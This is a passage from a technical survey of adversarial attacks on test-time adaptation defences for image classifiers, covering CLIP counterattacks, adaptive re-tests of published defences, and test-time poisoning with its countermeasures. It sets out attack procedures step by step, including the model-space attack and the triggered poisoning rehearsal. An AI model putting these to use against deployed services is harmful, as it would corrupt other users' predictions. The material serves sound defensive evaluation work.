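At an attack budget of 4/255, TTC took five steps instead of two and raised robust accuracy from 0.09% to 20.63%, while clean accuracy fell to 55.99%. Too few steps leave a strong attack in place and too many can damage the image, so the right number depends on the attack's strength, which a defender usually does not know. TTC added only two to three points to two versions of CLIP that had already been adversarially fine-tuned with labels. Xing and colleagues explain that such training makes the features less sensitive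 to small changes in the image, so the counterattack has less effect.

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, set out to fix TTC's weakness against strong attacks. They argue that TTC takes its direction from a single image that the attacker has already corrupted, and that its threshold makes an all-or-nothing decision. Their successor, called MAC, adds several altered views of the image, made through geometric changes, colour changes, blur and noise, and runs a counterattack on every view, including the original. It also alters each view at random to see how much its features change, a quantity $d_i$, and multiplies that view's counterattack by

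$$w_i = \sigma\left(\frac{d_i - \tau_{\text{thres}}}{\tau_{\text{temp}}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the one-number classifier. A view exactly at the threshold gets half the counterattack, and views with larger changes get more. MAC averages CLIP's scores over all views to choose the class. Like TTC, it leaves the model unchanged and starts afresh with each image.

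MAC treats features that are sensitive to changes in the image as a sign of attack, whereas TTC treats insensitive features as the sign. The findings need not conflict, because TTC adds only small random noise, while MAC also distorts, recolours and blurs the image. Kim and Um found that on ImageNet the average change in features under MAC's alterations grew steadily with the strength of the attack.

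On Caltech101, TTC and MAC had similar accuracy on clean images (90.5% and 90.9%) and under a one-step attack at 1/255 (78.8% and 82.0%). Under a hundred-step attack at 4/255, TTC fell to 26.3% and MAC only to 80.6%. Kim and Um describe an attacker who has full access to CLIP's parameters and maximises the loss on the submitted image, but MAC averages its scores over that image and several altered views of it. The altered views may explain why MAC lost so little accuracy under the much stronger attack. An attack that optimised the perturbation over many random views would be a harder test.

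### Signals and reported figures

The table compares accuracy without and with adaptation for six of the methods. The figures can't be used to rank the methods because the data, models and perturbation budgets differ. The baseline is the static model for Dent and TTAC++, purification alone for self-training on point clouds, the fixed robust prompt for TAPT, unprotected CLIP for TTC, and TTC for MAC.

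| Method | Signal that replaces the label | What carries over | Attack and what it was fitted to | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dent | Confidence of the predictions in a batch | Nothing | AutoAttack, 8/255, on the static network | 42.0 → 50.0 | 85.8 → 86.5 |
| TTAC++ | Pseudo-labels from altered copies, and stored class statistics | The model | PGD, 8/255, frozen before adaptation | 6.93 → 73.74 | No clean images in the stream |
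| Purified self-training (CurveNet, ModelNet40) | Pseudo-labels on purified objects, and stored feature statistics | The model | PGD, 0.05 per coordinate, on the original weights | 69.9 → 77.4 | 80.4 → 84.1 |
| TAPT | Agreement between views, and stored feature statistics | Nothing | AutoAttack, 1/255, before the prompt changes | 17.2 → 53.8 | 10.4 points higher |
| TTC | Distance from the received image's features | Nothing | PGD, 1/255, on CLIP without the defence | 2.70 → 39.17 | 61.51 → 59.75 |
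| MAC (Caltech101) | Distance from the features of several views | Nothing | PGD, 4/255, on the image as submitted | 26.3 → 80.6 | 90.5 → 90.9 |

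## Re-tests by attackers who know the defence adapts

Most of the robustness figures in the previous section come from attacks that ignore the defence's adaptation. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, including its adaptation rule. Between them, Chen and colleagues and Croce and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences, using adaptive attacks or better-chosen non-adaptive ones. On CIFAR-10, each defence built on an adversarially trained network kept at most a small part of its claimed advantage over the static model.

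### Why standard attacks overrate these defences

When a model adapts to test data, each pixel value in the input affects the loss both directly and through the model's update. To get the full gradient of the loss, the attacker must differentiate through every adaptation step. Over many steps the gradient can vanish or explode, and some adaptation rules contain operations with no usable derivative.

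A common workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the loss, then computes the gradient as if the defence were a simpler function, usually one that returns the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA can work less well for defences that take many steps.

Sometimes a defence's gradient exists but is useless to an attacker. The anti-adversary method, one of the defences tested, shifts each image to make the classifier more confident in its existing prediction. This cannot change the prediction, so it adds no robustness. But it makes the loss nearly flat almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks have no useful direction to follow. The method's developers reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

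If the defence makes random choices, attackers usually average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). The extra runs multiply the computation needed to attack a defence that may already be slow.

AutoAttack's default output also misleads testers who attack a static model and then test its adapting version on the results. The standard software returns the original image unperturbed if the attack fails, and does not further increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer if it succeeds. If the static model is robust, most of the images submitted to the adapting version are therefore clean. The default makes no difference when the tester attacks and tests the same static model.

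Croce and colleagues measured the effect on SODEF, a defence that passes a network's features through a differential equation to stabilise them. On images from AutoAttack, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the static model. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when they instead submitted the strongest perturbation found for every image, whether or not the attack had succeeded.

### An attack on many adapted models

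The obvious way to attack a defence that learns from the attacked batch is to perturb the batch to fool the current model, run the defence on the result to get a new model, and repeat these steps in the hope that the batch and the model stop changing. Chen and colleagues call this the fixed-point attack. It can fail because a batch that fools the current model may not fool the new model that the defence builds from that batch.

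In the invented example below, the attacker can choose among three perturbed batches. The table shows each model's error rate on each batch.

| | Static model | Model adapted to batch 1 | Model adapted to batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| Batch 2 | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Batch 3 | 70% | 70% | 65% |

Batch 1 works best against the static model, but the model misclassifies only 20% of it after adapting to it. Batch 2 works best against that adapted model, but adapting to batch 2 reduces the error on it to 25%. Batch 1 is then the best attack again, so an attacker who always targets the latest model keeps alternating between the two batches. Batch 3 is not the best attack on any of the three models, but it causes an error of at least 65% on each.

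Chen and colleagues look for perturbations like batch 3. They replace the attacker's original objective with

$$\max_{U'} \; \min_{\bar U \text{ near } U'} L\big(\Gamma(\bar U),\, U',\, Y\big)$$

where $\Gamma(\bar U)$ is the model that the defence builds from a batch $\bar U$ similar to $U'$. The perturbed batch must now fool a whole family of adapted models, which they call a model space. This looks harder, but the attacker no longer needs to know exactly which model $U'$ will produce. Their greedy model-space attack works as follows.

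1. Start a collection of models with the static model.
2. Use PGD to compute one perturbed batch that fools the whole collection. One version of the attack raises the average loss over the models, and the other raises the loss of whichever model the batch fools least.
3. Run the defence on this batch with the attacker's own random choices, and add the resulting model to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for ten rounds in most of the experiments.
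5. Send the batch that caused the highest error in the model adapted to it.

In the example, the averaging version would choose batch 3 in the second round, because the two models collected by then have an average error of 70% on it, compared with 55% on batch 1 and 60% on batch 2. Batch 3 may still fail to fool the model adapted to it, but perturbations that fool several different models often fool others.

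### Dent, RMC and domain-adversarial training

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column shows the more damaging version of the model-space attack. The attacker knew each defence's adaptation rule but could not see its random choices or the updated models that RMC carries forward.

| Defence | Static model | Prepared AutoAttack | Prepared PGD | Fixed-point attack | Model-space attack |
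|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dent+ on Carmon and colleagues' network | 57.3 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| RMC on an ordinary network | 0.0 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| RMC on an adversarially trained network | 44.3 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 39.6 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.0 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 5.5 |

Dent+ had 80.1% robust accuracy when AutoAttack ran against the model while it adapted, as in its developers' main test. That was 22.8 points higher than the static model, but nearly all of this advantage disappeared under a *prepared* attack. To prepare it, Chen and colleagues ran PGD on the static model 14 times for each image, with different starting points and target classes, and kept the perturbation that gave a wrong class the highest probability.

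An attack is more likely to survive Dent's update if it makes the model highly confident in the wrong class. A small update may reverse the answer if the attack stops as soon as the wrong class reaches 51%, but at 99%, minimising entropy will probably reinforce the error. The model-space attack did no better than this simple high-confidence attack, so Dent's original tests were weak mainly because of the choice of attack. Across seven static models, Dent+ changed accuracy under the most damaging attack by between −0.6 and +2.4 points.

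When the attacker also sorted the images by label, Dent+ on Carmon and colleagues' network scored 51.8%, more than five points below the static model.

The attacker did have to simulate the adaptation against RMC. On the adversarially trained network, RMC's accuracy was 77.9% under prepared AutoAttack but fell to 39.6% when the attack simulated the adaptation, below the static model's 44.3%. The gap persisted across five repeated runs, which averaged about 39% for RMC and 43.6% for the static model. RMC raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9%. It retrains on perturbed images computed in advance, which is weaker than adversarial training against the current model and may explain why clean accuracy rose while robustness fell.

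Hiding the updated models still gave RMC some protection. In their other 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues let the attacker see the model after it had adapted to 100 attacked images. Accuracy on the next image was 16.8%. An extended version of RMC, which recomputes its stored perturbations with the current model, was 81.5% accurate under ordinary PGD in this setting and 23.5% accurate under the model-space attack.

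Chen and colleagues tried domain-adversarial training, a method for natural shifts, as a defence. It trains a network from scratch on the labelled training images and the unlabeled attacked batch. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from the main network's features which set an image came from. The main network learns to classify the training images while making its features useless to the discriminator. It should therefore learn to ignore whatever the perturbations changed, without needing pseudo-labels.

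This defence worked fairly well against every attack except the one on the model space. Accuracy was 54.0% under the fixed-point attack and 5.5% under the model-space attack, which is the clearest evidence that fooling several adapted models at once can matter. A defence could withstand an attacker who knew its rule and simulated it, and still have almost no robustness.

The defender's private randomness can hide such a weakness at first. On handwritten digits, the averaging version of the attack produced a batch on which domain-adversarial training scored 10.97% in the attacker's simulation but 79.37% when the defender made its own random choices. Chen and colleagues explain that the batch had not fooled the whole model space, since some models from earlier rounds still classified up to 71.28% of it correctly. The other version of the attack, which concentrates on the model it fools least,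 reduced the defender's accuracy to 6.17%.

### The abstaining learner on traffic signs

Goldwasser and colleagues' abstaining algorithm, Rejectron, has a practical version that trains a discriminator to distinguish training images from the received batch. It abstains on images that the discriminator clearly identifies as coming from the batch rather than the training set. Chen and colleagues tested this version on photographs of ten kinds of German traffic sign, with batches that were half normal and half attacked. The classifier itself was 99.63% accurate on clean images.

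The algorithm worked as intended against PGD perturbations. But a different attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small total size, produced images so similar to clean ones that the discriminator accepted them, and the classifier got many of them wrong. The attacker computed these perturbations using only the classifier and did not need to account for the discriminator.

In another test, Chen and colleagues made the normal images slightly brighter. The classifier was still 98.90% accurate on them, but the algorithm abstained on all of them. Neither result contradicts Rejectron's guarantee, because deep networks do not meet the guarantee's conditions and its limit on abstentions does not cover brightened images. In practice, though, abstaining whenever the lighting changes would be a serious fault.

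### Nine defences and their cost

Croce and colleagues selected nine recent defences that run an optimisation or other iterative procedure for each prediction, and chose an attack to suit each one. They assumed the attacker had full access to the defence except its random numbers. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the other defences.

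| Defence | What it changes | Claimed | Re-tested | Static model | Time per prediction, relative to the static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, the differential-equation layer | Features | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| HD, a counterattack against all classes | Image | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Image | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| AID-purifier, which uses an attack detector | Image | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
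| Mao and colleagues' contrastive task | Image | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Closed-loop control of the features | Features | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Purification by agreement between altered copies | Image | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| ATLD+, repair with a discriminator | Image | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| ADP, purification with a generative model | Image | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The figure of 34.5% for closed-loop control is what Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the original test. Its developers had reported 50%.

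The five defences in the upper rows start from a robust static model. None improves on it, and four make it slightly worse. Several of these tests used 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at 60% accuracy, so the losses of one or two points could be due to chance. The 5.5-point loss with AID-purifier is less likely to be.

The other four start from models with little or no robustness and add some. ADP adds by far the most, but its 33.7% is still well below what adversarial training achieves. In a presentation of the study, Croce and colleagues likewise conclude that adapting a non-robust model may give it some robustness, but less than adversarial training would.

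A defence's measured benefit can depend heavily on the rest of the batch, as it does for the contrastive defence of Mao and colleagues. This defence compares each image with others, which in the published software come from the same attacked batch. Under a prepared attack, its accuracy was 63.9%, 4.5 points above the static model's. When Croce and colleagues kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker, the gain disappeared. They had to use batches of 50 images instead of the original 512, which may have weakened the defence, but their prepared attacks gave nearly the same figures as the original tests.

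AID-purifier did look useful on photographs of house numbers, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% under a direct attack. A longer attack reduced this to 25.0%, and an even longer one might have reduced it further. The baseline was also poor, since ordinary adversarial training could give a static model more than 40% on the same task.

### Retraining after the attacker has moved

One method, which Chen and colleagues call transductive adversarial training, kept a clear advantage under the model-space attack. When a batch arrives, the defender adversarially trains a model from new random weights. By then the attacker has already committed to the perturbations, so they cannot be aimed at this particular model.

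The attack used perturbations that fooled ten models at once, all trained in the same way but with different random choices, and was tested on an eleventh. On CIFAR-10, the eleventh model's robust accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for a static model trained in the same way and attacked by someone who knew its weights. On handwritten digits, the eleventh model scored 94.3% and the static model 86.6%.

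The gain seems to come from the fresh randomness, which keeps the weights secret, rather than from learning from the test inputs. Chen and colleagues did not run a separate experiment to confirm this. They summarise the method as retraining "on a new batch of test-time data", but the training they describe does not use the test inputs. It uses the settings of ordinary adversarial training, with half clean and half perturbed training images.

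If so, the result is weak evidence that unlabeled inputs improve robustness, because a defender could get similar protection from any adversarially trained model whose weights the attacker doesn't know. The protection might not last once an attacker can query the model and test perturbations on it. Retraining for every batch would restore the secrecy, but on CIFAR-10 each retraining took 110 passes through the training set.

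A related method does use the test inputs. Chen and colleagues combined adversarial training with the feature matching of domain-adversarial training:

$$\min_{F} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\in D'}\big[L(F, x', y)\big] \;+\; \alpha \, d\big(\phi(D'),\, \phi(U')\big)$$

Here $D'$ is the perturbed training set, $U'$ is the received batch, $\phi$ gives the network's features, and $d$ measures the distance between the two sets of features. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly training brings them together. Under the strongest attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.5%, compared with 41.1% for adversarial training alone.

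That is a larger gain than 45.3% to 54.1%, but the networks differed, and so did the attacks on the static models. This method also starts from fresh random weights, so part of its gain comes from that randomness too. Isolating the contribution of the test inputs would require training the same network twice with fresh randomness, once with the matching term and once without it.

### Diffusion and compression

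A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Diffusion purification adds noise to a received image, removes it with such a model, and then classifies the result. It needs no labels and leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) trace how the method's measured robustness on CIFAR-10 fell in later tests. The original paper reported 70.64% under AutoAttack. One later group, using full gradients and averaging over the random noise, estimated 46.84%, and another estimated 45.83%. A further test that controlled the randomness found 16.8%.

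Liu and Wei argue that the robustness has two sources. The random noise makes it hard for an attacker to find good perturbations, even with averaging. The purification also has an effect of its own, which remains when the noise is fixed. It then maps slightly different versions of an image to nearly the same output, shrinking the radius of a set of versions from about 1.0 to 0.24. It does not recover the clean image, since in their measurements the purified image was about three times as far from the clean original as the attacked image was.

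The 16.8% figure understates robustness if the defender can keep the noise secret and the attacker has only one try, but even 46% may overstate it if the attacker can resubmit the same image.

Compression can remove perturbations by discarding fine detail, and it takes less computation. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, re-tested several compression defences on ImageNet with attacks fitted to each. In one attack, they trained a small network to imitate the compression and took gradients through the imitation. With JPEG compression, a standard ResNet-50 classifier kept only 0.24% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The two best systems, which fill in lost detail with realistic textures, kept about 21%. With less realistic settings, they kept 12.2% and 8.6%.

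Räber and colleagues argue that this remaining robustness does not come from faulty gradients. Their attacks used ten PGD steps unless stated otherwise, so attacks with more steps might lower it. They also observe that an improved version of diffusion purification had been tested only against the attack that broke its predecessor, though a repaired defence also needs testing against a new attack.

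### The CLIP defences

The defences for CLIP described earlier are newer than the methods Croce and colleagues tested, but their reported gains come from the kinds of test that have misled developers before.

TTC closely resembles HD, one of the nine defences in the table. Both start from random noise and take gradient steps that move the image away from the classifier's current answer. On Carmon and colleagues' network, HD appeared to raise robust accuracy from 59.2% to 65.5% under a prepared attack. Croce and colleagues then computed perturbations through a shortened, five-step version of HD and averaged over its random starts. Robust accuracy fell to 59.6%, and to 59.2% when they counted an image as robust only if both attacks failed.

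An attacker could apply the same method to TTC, which takes only two gradient steps at its main setting. We can't predict from the comparison with HD how far TTC's 39.17% would fall, because HD used the same budget as the attacker, while TTC used four times the attacker's budget and changes CLIP's features without using class predictions. But unprotected CLIP has almost no robustness, and most of the non-robust models in the table ended up with very little robustness.

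The default setting of AutoAttack is a particular concern for TAPT. If the perturbed images included originals on which the attack had failed, or images that had barely crossed the decision boundary, a small change to the prompt could restore many correct answers. This could explain why TAPT did slightly better under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is normally weaker. A re-test would need to optimise the perturbation through the prompt update and keep the strongest one for every image. A re-test of MAC would also need to average over the random views.

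### Recommendations for testing

Croce and colleagues extend earlier guidelines for static models with steps for defences that adapt. The following checklist combines their guidelines with points about batches from Chen and colleagues.

- Prepare attacks on the static model and on other public models, then submit them to the adapting defence. Include perturbations that failed on the static model, not the unperturbed originals.
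- Run attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack, which sees the class scores, and RayS, which sees only the label. The adapting defence should do better than the static model under both.
- Attack the full defence with gradients through the adaptation wherever possible, using several loss functions and many restarts.
- If those gradients are missing or useless, try several approximations. Against the purification method that compares altered copies, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images.
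- Average over the defence's random choices, or fix them during the attack.
- If the defence learns from a batch, look for perturbations that fool several adapted models, and state whether the attacker can see the updated models and choose the order of the inputs.
- Design at least one attack for the particular defence, and treat AutoAttack only as a baseline.
- Report how much computation each prediction takes alongside the robust accuracy.

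A tester should be suspicious when an attack does more damage than one that should be stronger. In the developers' own tests of AID-purifier and the contrastive defence, attacks that ignored the defence did more damage than attacks that took it into account. In the original tests of purification by altered copies, one-step attacks often did more damage than many-step attacks. Stronger attacks later reduced the reported accuracy of all three defences.

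### Attackers with less knowledge

Several of these defences failed against attackers who knew very little. Robustness against uninformed attackers is still useful, and a defender could argue that real attackers rarely know as much as the attackers in these re-tests. Su and colleagues made a similar point about cloud services, whose users cannot see the current weights.

The attack on the anti-adversary method needed only predicted labels and 10,000 queries. The attacks that removed nearly all the gains of Dent+ and SODEF used the static model, which is often public, and required no knowledge of how the defence worked. The attacker of RMC had to know the adaptation rule and have suitable training data, but did not need to know the model's current state. Only the re-tests of defences such as ADP relied on full access to the defence's internal calculations.

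An attacker can also learn how a defence works more easily than a defender can change it, at least once the method is published. The computation an attack requires may be a better obstacle. The attack on ADP needed 2,000 gradient calculations per image, because it took ten steps and averaged each gradient over 200 random runs. Croce and colleagues suggest that slow defences could become worthwhile if they added more computation for the attacker than for the defender. So far, the defender has to do the extra computation on every input, including clean ones, while an attacker does it only for the images they choose to attack.

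## Attacks that exploit the adaptation itself

The attackers in those re-tests wanted a model to misclassify their own images. If the model adapts to its inputs, an attacker can also send inputs meant to make it err on other people's images, which is called test-time poisoning. A static model is immune because one user's inputs can't change how it classifies another's. An adapting model can also degrade by accident when it trains on its own wrong pseudo-labels, but a poisoner looks for the inputs that do the most damage.

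### How one input changes the answer to another

Batch normalisation is one way an attacker can change the model's predictions on other users' images, because the mean and standard deviation depend on everyone's images. Suppose five people each send an image, and at one point in the network the images produce the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so normalisation turns the 4 into $(4-3)/1.41 = 0.71$. If the fifth person is an attacker whose image produces 30 instead of 5, the mean rises to 8, the standard deviation rises to 11.05, and the 4 becomes $(4-8)/11.05 = -0.36$. If positive values count towards "cat" and negative ones towards "dog", the model may now classify the fourth person's unaltered picture of a cat as a dog.

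The median of the five values is 3 in both cases. A network that subtracted the median instead of the mean would still give the fourth image a positive value.

Batch statistics are discarded after each batch, but many methods also keep some state between batches. Suppose a model keeps a running average, currently 3, and gives each new value a weight of 0.1. A value of 30 moves the average to $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 30 = 5.7$, which affects all later users until ordinary inputs bring the average back down. Gradient steps on shared parameters have similar lasting effects.

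How exposed a defence is to these attacks therefore depends on what its users share. TAPT, TTC and MAC are not exposed through either route. Dent is exposed within each batch, while RMC and TTAC++ are exposed over time.

### Attacks within a batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that a few malicious inputs can be enough. An ordinary attacker alters the image that the model should get wrong. Their attacker leaves that image, $x$, alone and chooses a set of malicious images $X_{\text{mal}}$ for the same batch:

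$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}} L\big(f(x;\, \theta(X_{\text{mal}} \cup X_{\text{ben}})),\, \tilde y\big)$$

Here $X_{\text{ben}}$ contains the other users' images, including $x$. The model $f$ uses the parameters and statistics $\theta$ obtained by adapting to the whole batch, and $\tilde y$ is the wrong label the attacker wants for $x$. The attacker solves this problem with PGD, recomputing the batch statistics at every step. In most of the experiments, the attacker ignored the gradient step that methods such as Tent also take, because a single step changes the parameters only slightly. The attacker therefore does not need to know which adaptation method the defender uses.

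This attacker is otherwise very powerful. They know the model's current parameters, can see every image in the batch, and may submit any valid image. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced the chosen wrong label in batches of 200 corrupted images. Each range covers six adaptation methods.

| Image collection | 2.5% malicious | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
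| CIFAR-10-C | – | 23.2–25.9 | 45.7–55.5 | 82.9–92.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 26.1–46.8 | 71.6–93.7 | 99.9–100 |
| ImageNet-C | 57.9–80.8 | 92.8–99.5 | 100 | – |

The highest figure in each range comes from the method that only recomputes the batch statistics. It keeps nothing between batches, so resetting the model after every batch would not stop the attack. The number of normalisation layers seems to matter more. With 20% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, this method gave the attacker's label in 92.8% of trials on a network with 28 such layers and 79.1% on one with 16.

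The attacker can also try to cause as many errors as possible. On ImageNet-C, with 10% malicious images, Tent's error on the other users' images rose from 45.45% to 75.01%. An attacker who wants to avoid notice can instead add a term to the objective that keeps predictions correct on the other users' non-targeted images. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on those images then fell by only about two percentage points, while the targeted attack still succeeded in over 75% of trials.

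When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to 8/255, the malicious images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The attack then needed 32 malicious images per batch, instead of 16, for near-certain success on ImageNet-C.

### Attacks that build up over time

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* examines damage that persists between inputs. The attacker never sees the target model's parameters or outputs, but knows which adaptation method the model uses and has images similar to its training data. For most methods, the attacker trains a substitute model on those images, uses it to compute poisoned inputs, and submits them to the target. The perturbations can be as large as 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

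The method called DUA turned out to be especially easy to poison. It changes only the normalisation statistics, which it keeps as running averages:

$$\hat\mu_t = (1-w_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + w_t\,\mu_t, \qquad w_t = 0.1 \times 0.94^t + 0.005$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the mean computed from randomly altered copies of the $t$-th image. The weight $w_t$ starts near 0.1 and falls towards 0.005, so the first images count most. In a newly deployed model, the first ten images make up about 55% of the running average. This attack needs no substitute model, because images with added random noise are enough. On a CIFAR-100 network, ten such images reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 76.20% to 41.83%.

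Ordinary traffic can repair this damage. In a test on glass-blurred CIFAR-10 images, DUA's accuracy was 44.43% after 500 clean images followed by 500 poisoned ones. When the poisoned images came first, its accuracy was 66.17%, better than the static model's 58.10%. An attacker who wants lasting damage would have to keep sending poisoned images.

To attack test-time training, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the network fail the rotation task at all four angles. Training on these badly wrong rotation predictions damages the layers the network also uses for classification. Accuracy on the glass-blur images was 30.87% after 50 poisoned images and 26.97% after 100, compared with 61.90% for the static version.

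Tent was more resistant. The attacker sent images that maximized the substitute model's uncertainty, and 40 poisoned batches of 200 images (8,000 in total) lowered a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy by about 20 points. An attacker who can see the batch and targets its statistics needs at most a few dozen images.

### How much the attacker has to know

Su and colleagues argue that earlier attacks assumed too much access. In their cloud-service setting, the attacker sees neither the current weights nor anyone else's inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider could see the whole batch, but they themselves concede that an outsider might struggle to do so and propose using similar images from the web instead.

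Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, accept the tighter limits. They say that FCA, a 2025 attack by Rifat and colleagues, does too. The attacker in Nguyen and Nguyen's paper knows only the model's initial weights, not the adaptation method. This attacker also has a narrower aim, which is to make the model mislabel only images that carry a trigger, such as small patches in the corners or a faint wave pattern. The attacker must get the trigger into the victim's picture beforehand, perhaps by putting a sticker on an object that the victim will photograph.

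Because this attacker cannot see the victims' images, they rehearse on their own. Each of 500 rounds goes as follows.

1. The attacker randomly divides their images into three groups, which play the victims, the ordinary users and the malicious inputs.
2. They add the trigger to the first group, leave the second unchanged, and add the current perturbations to the third.
3. They run all three groups through the initial model as one batch.
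4. They adjust the perturbations so that triggered images move towards the target class while predictions for the ordinary users stay as they were.

The two aims in step 4, attack and concealment, conflicted in 99.9% of rounds. Adding the two losses gave an average success rate of 37.65% on CIFAR-10-C. An update rule that prioritizes the attack over concealment raised it to 91.03%.

In the main experiments, the attacker supplied half of each 200-image batch and could change each colour value by up to 16/255. With the wave pattern and Tent, the attack succeeded on 89.59% of triggered images from CIFAR-10-C and 96.79% from ImageNet-C. The mix of predicted classes barely changed, so a defender watching for a sudden excess of one class would probably miss the attack.

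Nguyen and Nguyen added the rehearsal to the attacks by Su and colleagues and by Rifat and colleagues. Even so, these attacks did worse in the same test against Tent on CIFAR-10-C, at 25.39% and 54.80%. But they were designed to disrupt whole classes or the model in general, and these figures do not measure how well they do that.

| | Wu and colleagues | *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks* | Nguyen and Nguyen |
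|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows about the model | Its current parameters | Its adaptation method and the kind of images it learned from | Its initial parameters |
| Access to other users' images | Sees the whole batch | None | None, but victims' images carry the trigger |
| Allowed change to malicious images | Any valid image in most tests | 32/255 | 16/255 |
| Inputs in the main tests | 2.5% to 20% of a batch | From 10 images to 40 whole batches | Half of a batch |

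An attacker with less knowledge can therefore still succeed but seems to need more inputs. When Nguyen and Nguyen varied the attacker's share at random between 10% and 50% of each batch, average success fell to about 60%, and to about 38% when most shares were close to 10%. Supplying 100 of the 200 images in a batch would be difficult on a busy public service but might be easy on a quiet one. All three studies ran their attacks on benchmark images, not on deployed services.

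### Medians, filters and slower updates

MedBN replaces the batch mean with median-based statistics, for the reason that the five-number example illustrates. Its protection depends on how many inputs the attacker controls. If an attacker supplies a share $a$ of the batch and all of those values lie above everyone else's, the median of the batch moves to the point that exceeds a share

$$\frac{0.5}{1-a}$$

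of the ordinary values. With $a = 5\%$ this is 53%, close to the true median. With 20% it is 63%, and with 50% the median lies at the very top of the ordinary values or beyond.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested MedBN with half of each batch malicious, roughly the share at which a median stops offering any guarantee. The attack still succeeded on 72% to 84% of triggered images, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method, even though they had computed the perturbations on a network with ordinary batch statistics, without accounting for MedBN. An attacker who knew about the median would get no gradient from most inputs, because small changes to them do not move it, but could presumably use a smooth approximation, as attackers of other defences have done. The test does not show how well MedBN would resist such an attacker who controlled only 5% of the batch, a share at which it should work best.

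Wu and colleagues instead mixed the batch mean $\mu_t$ with the mean from training, $\mu_s$, which no attacker can reach at test time:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t$$

Wu and colleagues treated the variance in the same way. With $\tau = 0.6$, malicious inputs move the mean only 40% as far. They also used only the training statistics in the last few layers, where the attack had shifted the statistics most. Together, these changes lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 50 percentage points for an ordinary network, with a negligible loss of accuracy. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can compensate by using more malicious images, and Wu and colleagues warn that the attack may then succeed again.

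Filters that keep only confident predictions gave no visible protection against the triggered attack. Its success rate was 90.21% with EATA, which uses such a filter, and 89.59% with Tent, which does not. The malicious images had lower entropy than ordinary ones, although the attacker did not know about the filter. A filter would probably stop the poisoned images that *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks* used against Tent, because the attacker designed them to make the substitute model as uncertain as possible. An attacker who knew about the filter would instead choose images that the model classifies confidently.

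Averaging the model's weights over many updates initially worked much better, limiting the attack's success rate to about 13%. Nguyen and Nguyen then blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images so that their effects would add up over successive updates instead of cancelling out. This raised the success rate to about 41%, even though they had not optimised the perturbations against the averaging.

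Adversarial training also helps against these attacks. In experiments on test-time training, a model trained on poisoned images before deployment lost no accuracy when it received new poisoned images, but it was less accurate to begin with, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long. JPEG compression, coarser colours and random resizing did not prevent the damage. Adversarially trained networks lowered the success rate of the batch attack by Wu and colleagues by about 80 percentage points when the attacker controlled eight of the 200 images, but with 32 images the attack again succeeded more than 70% of the time.

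### SAFER

Koziak and Guo designed SAFER to protect both the model's current prediction and the update that follows it. It can be added to Tent and similar methods.

1. For each image, SAFER makes four randomly altered copies. Every copy gets at least one change that blurs the image or removes fine detail, and may also get others, such as a rotation or a change of contrast.
2. The network computes features for the original and the copies, giving five views of each image.
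3. SAFER measures how well the features of each view correlate with those of the other four across the batch. This gives each view $v$ a reliability score $r_v$.
4. It discards the view with the lowest score. On attacked images this should often be the original, because blurring weakens the perturbation in the copies.
5. It averages the class probabilities of the remaining views, with weights proportional to $\max(r_v, 0)$, and passes the result to Tent, which makes its usual update.

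The scores apply to the whole batch, so malicious images could in principle influence which view SAFER discards for everyone else.

The tests used three datasets, each with four kinds of image. PACS, for example, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The network trained on three kinds and then classified the fourth. Koziak and Guo computed perturbations of up to 8/255 on a separate model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four kinds, without attacks and with every image attacked.

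| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
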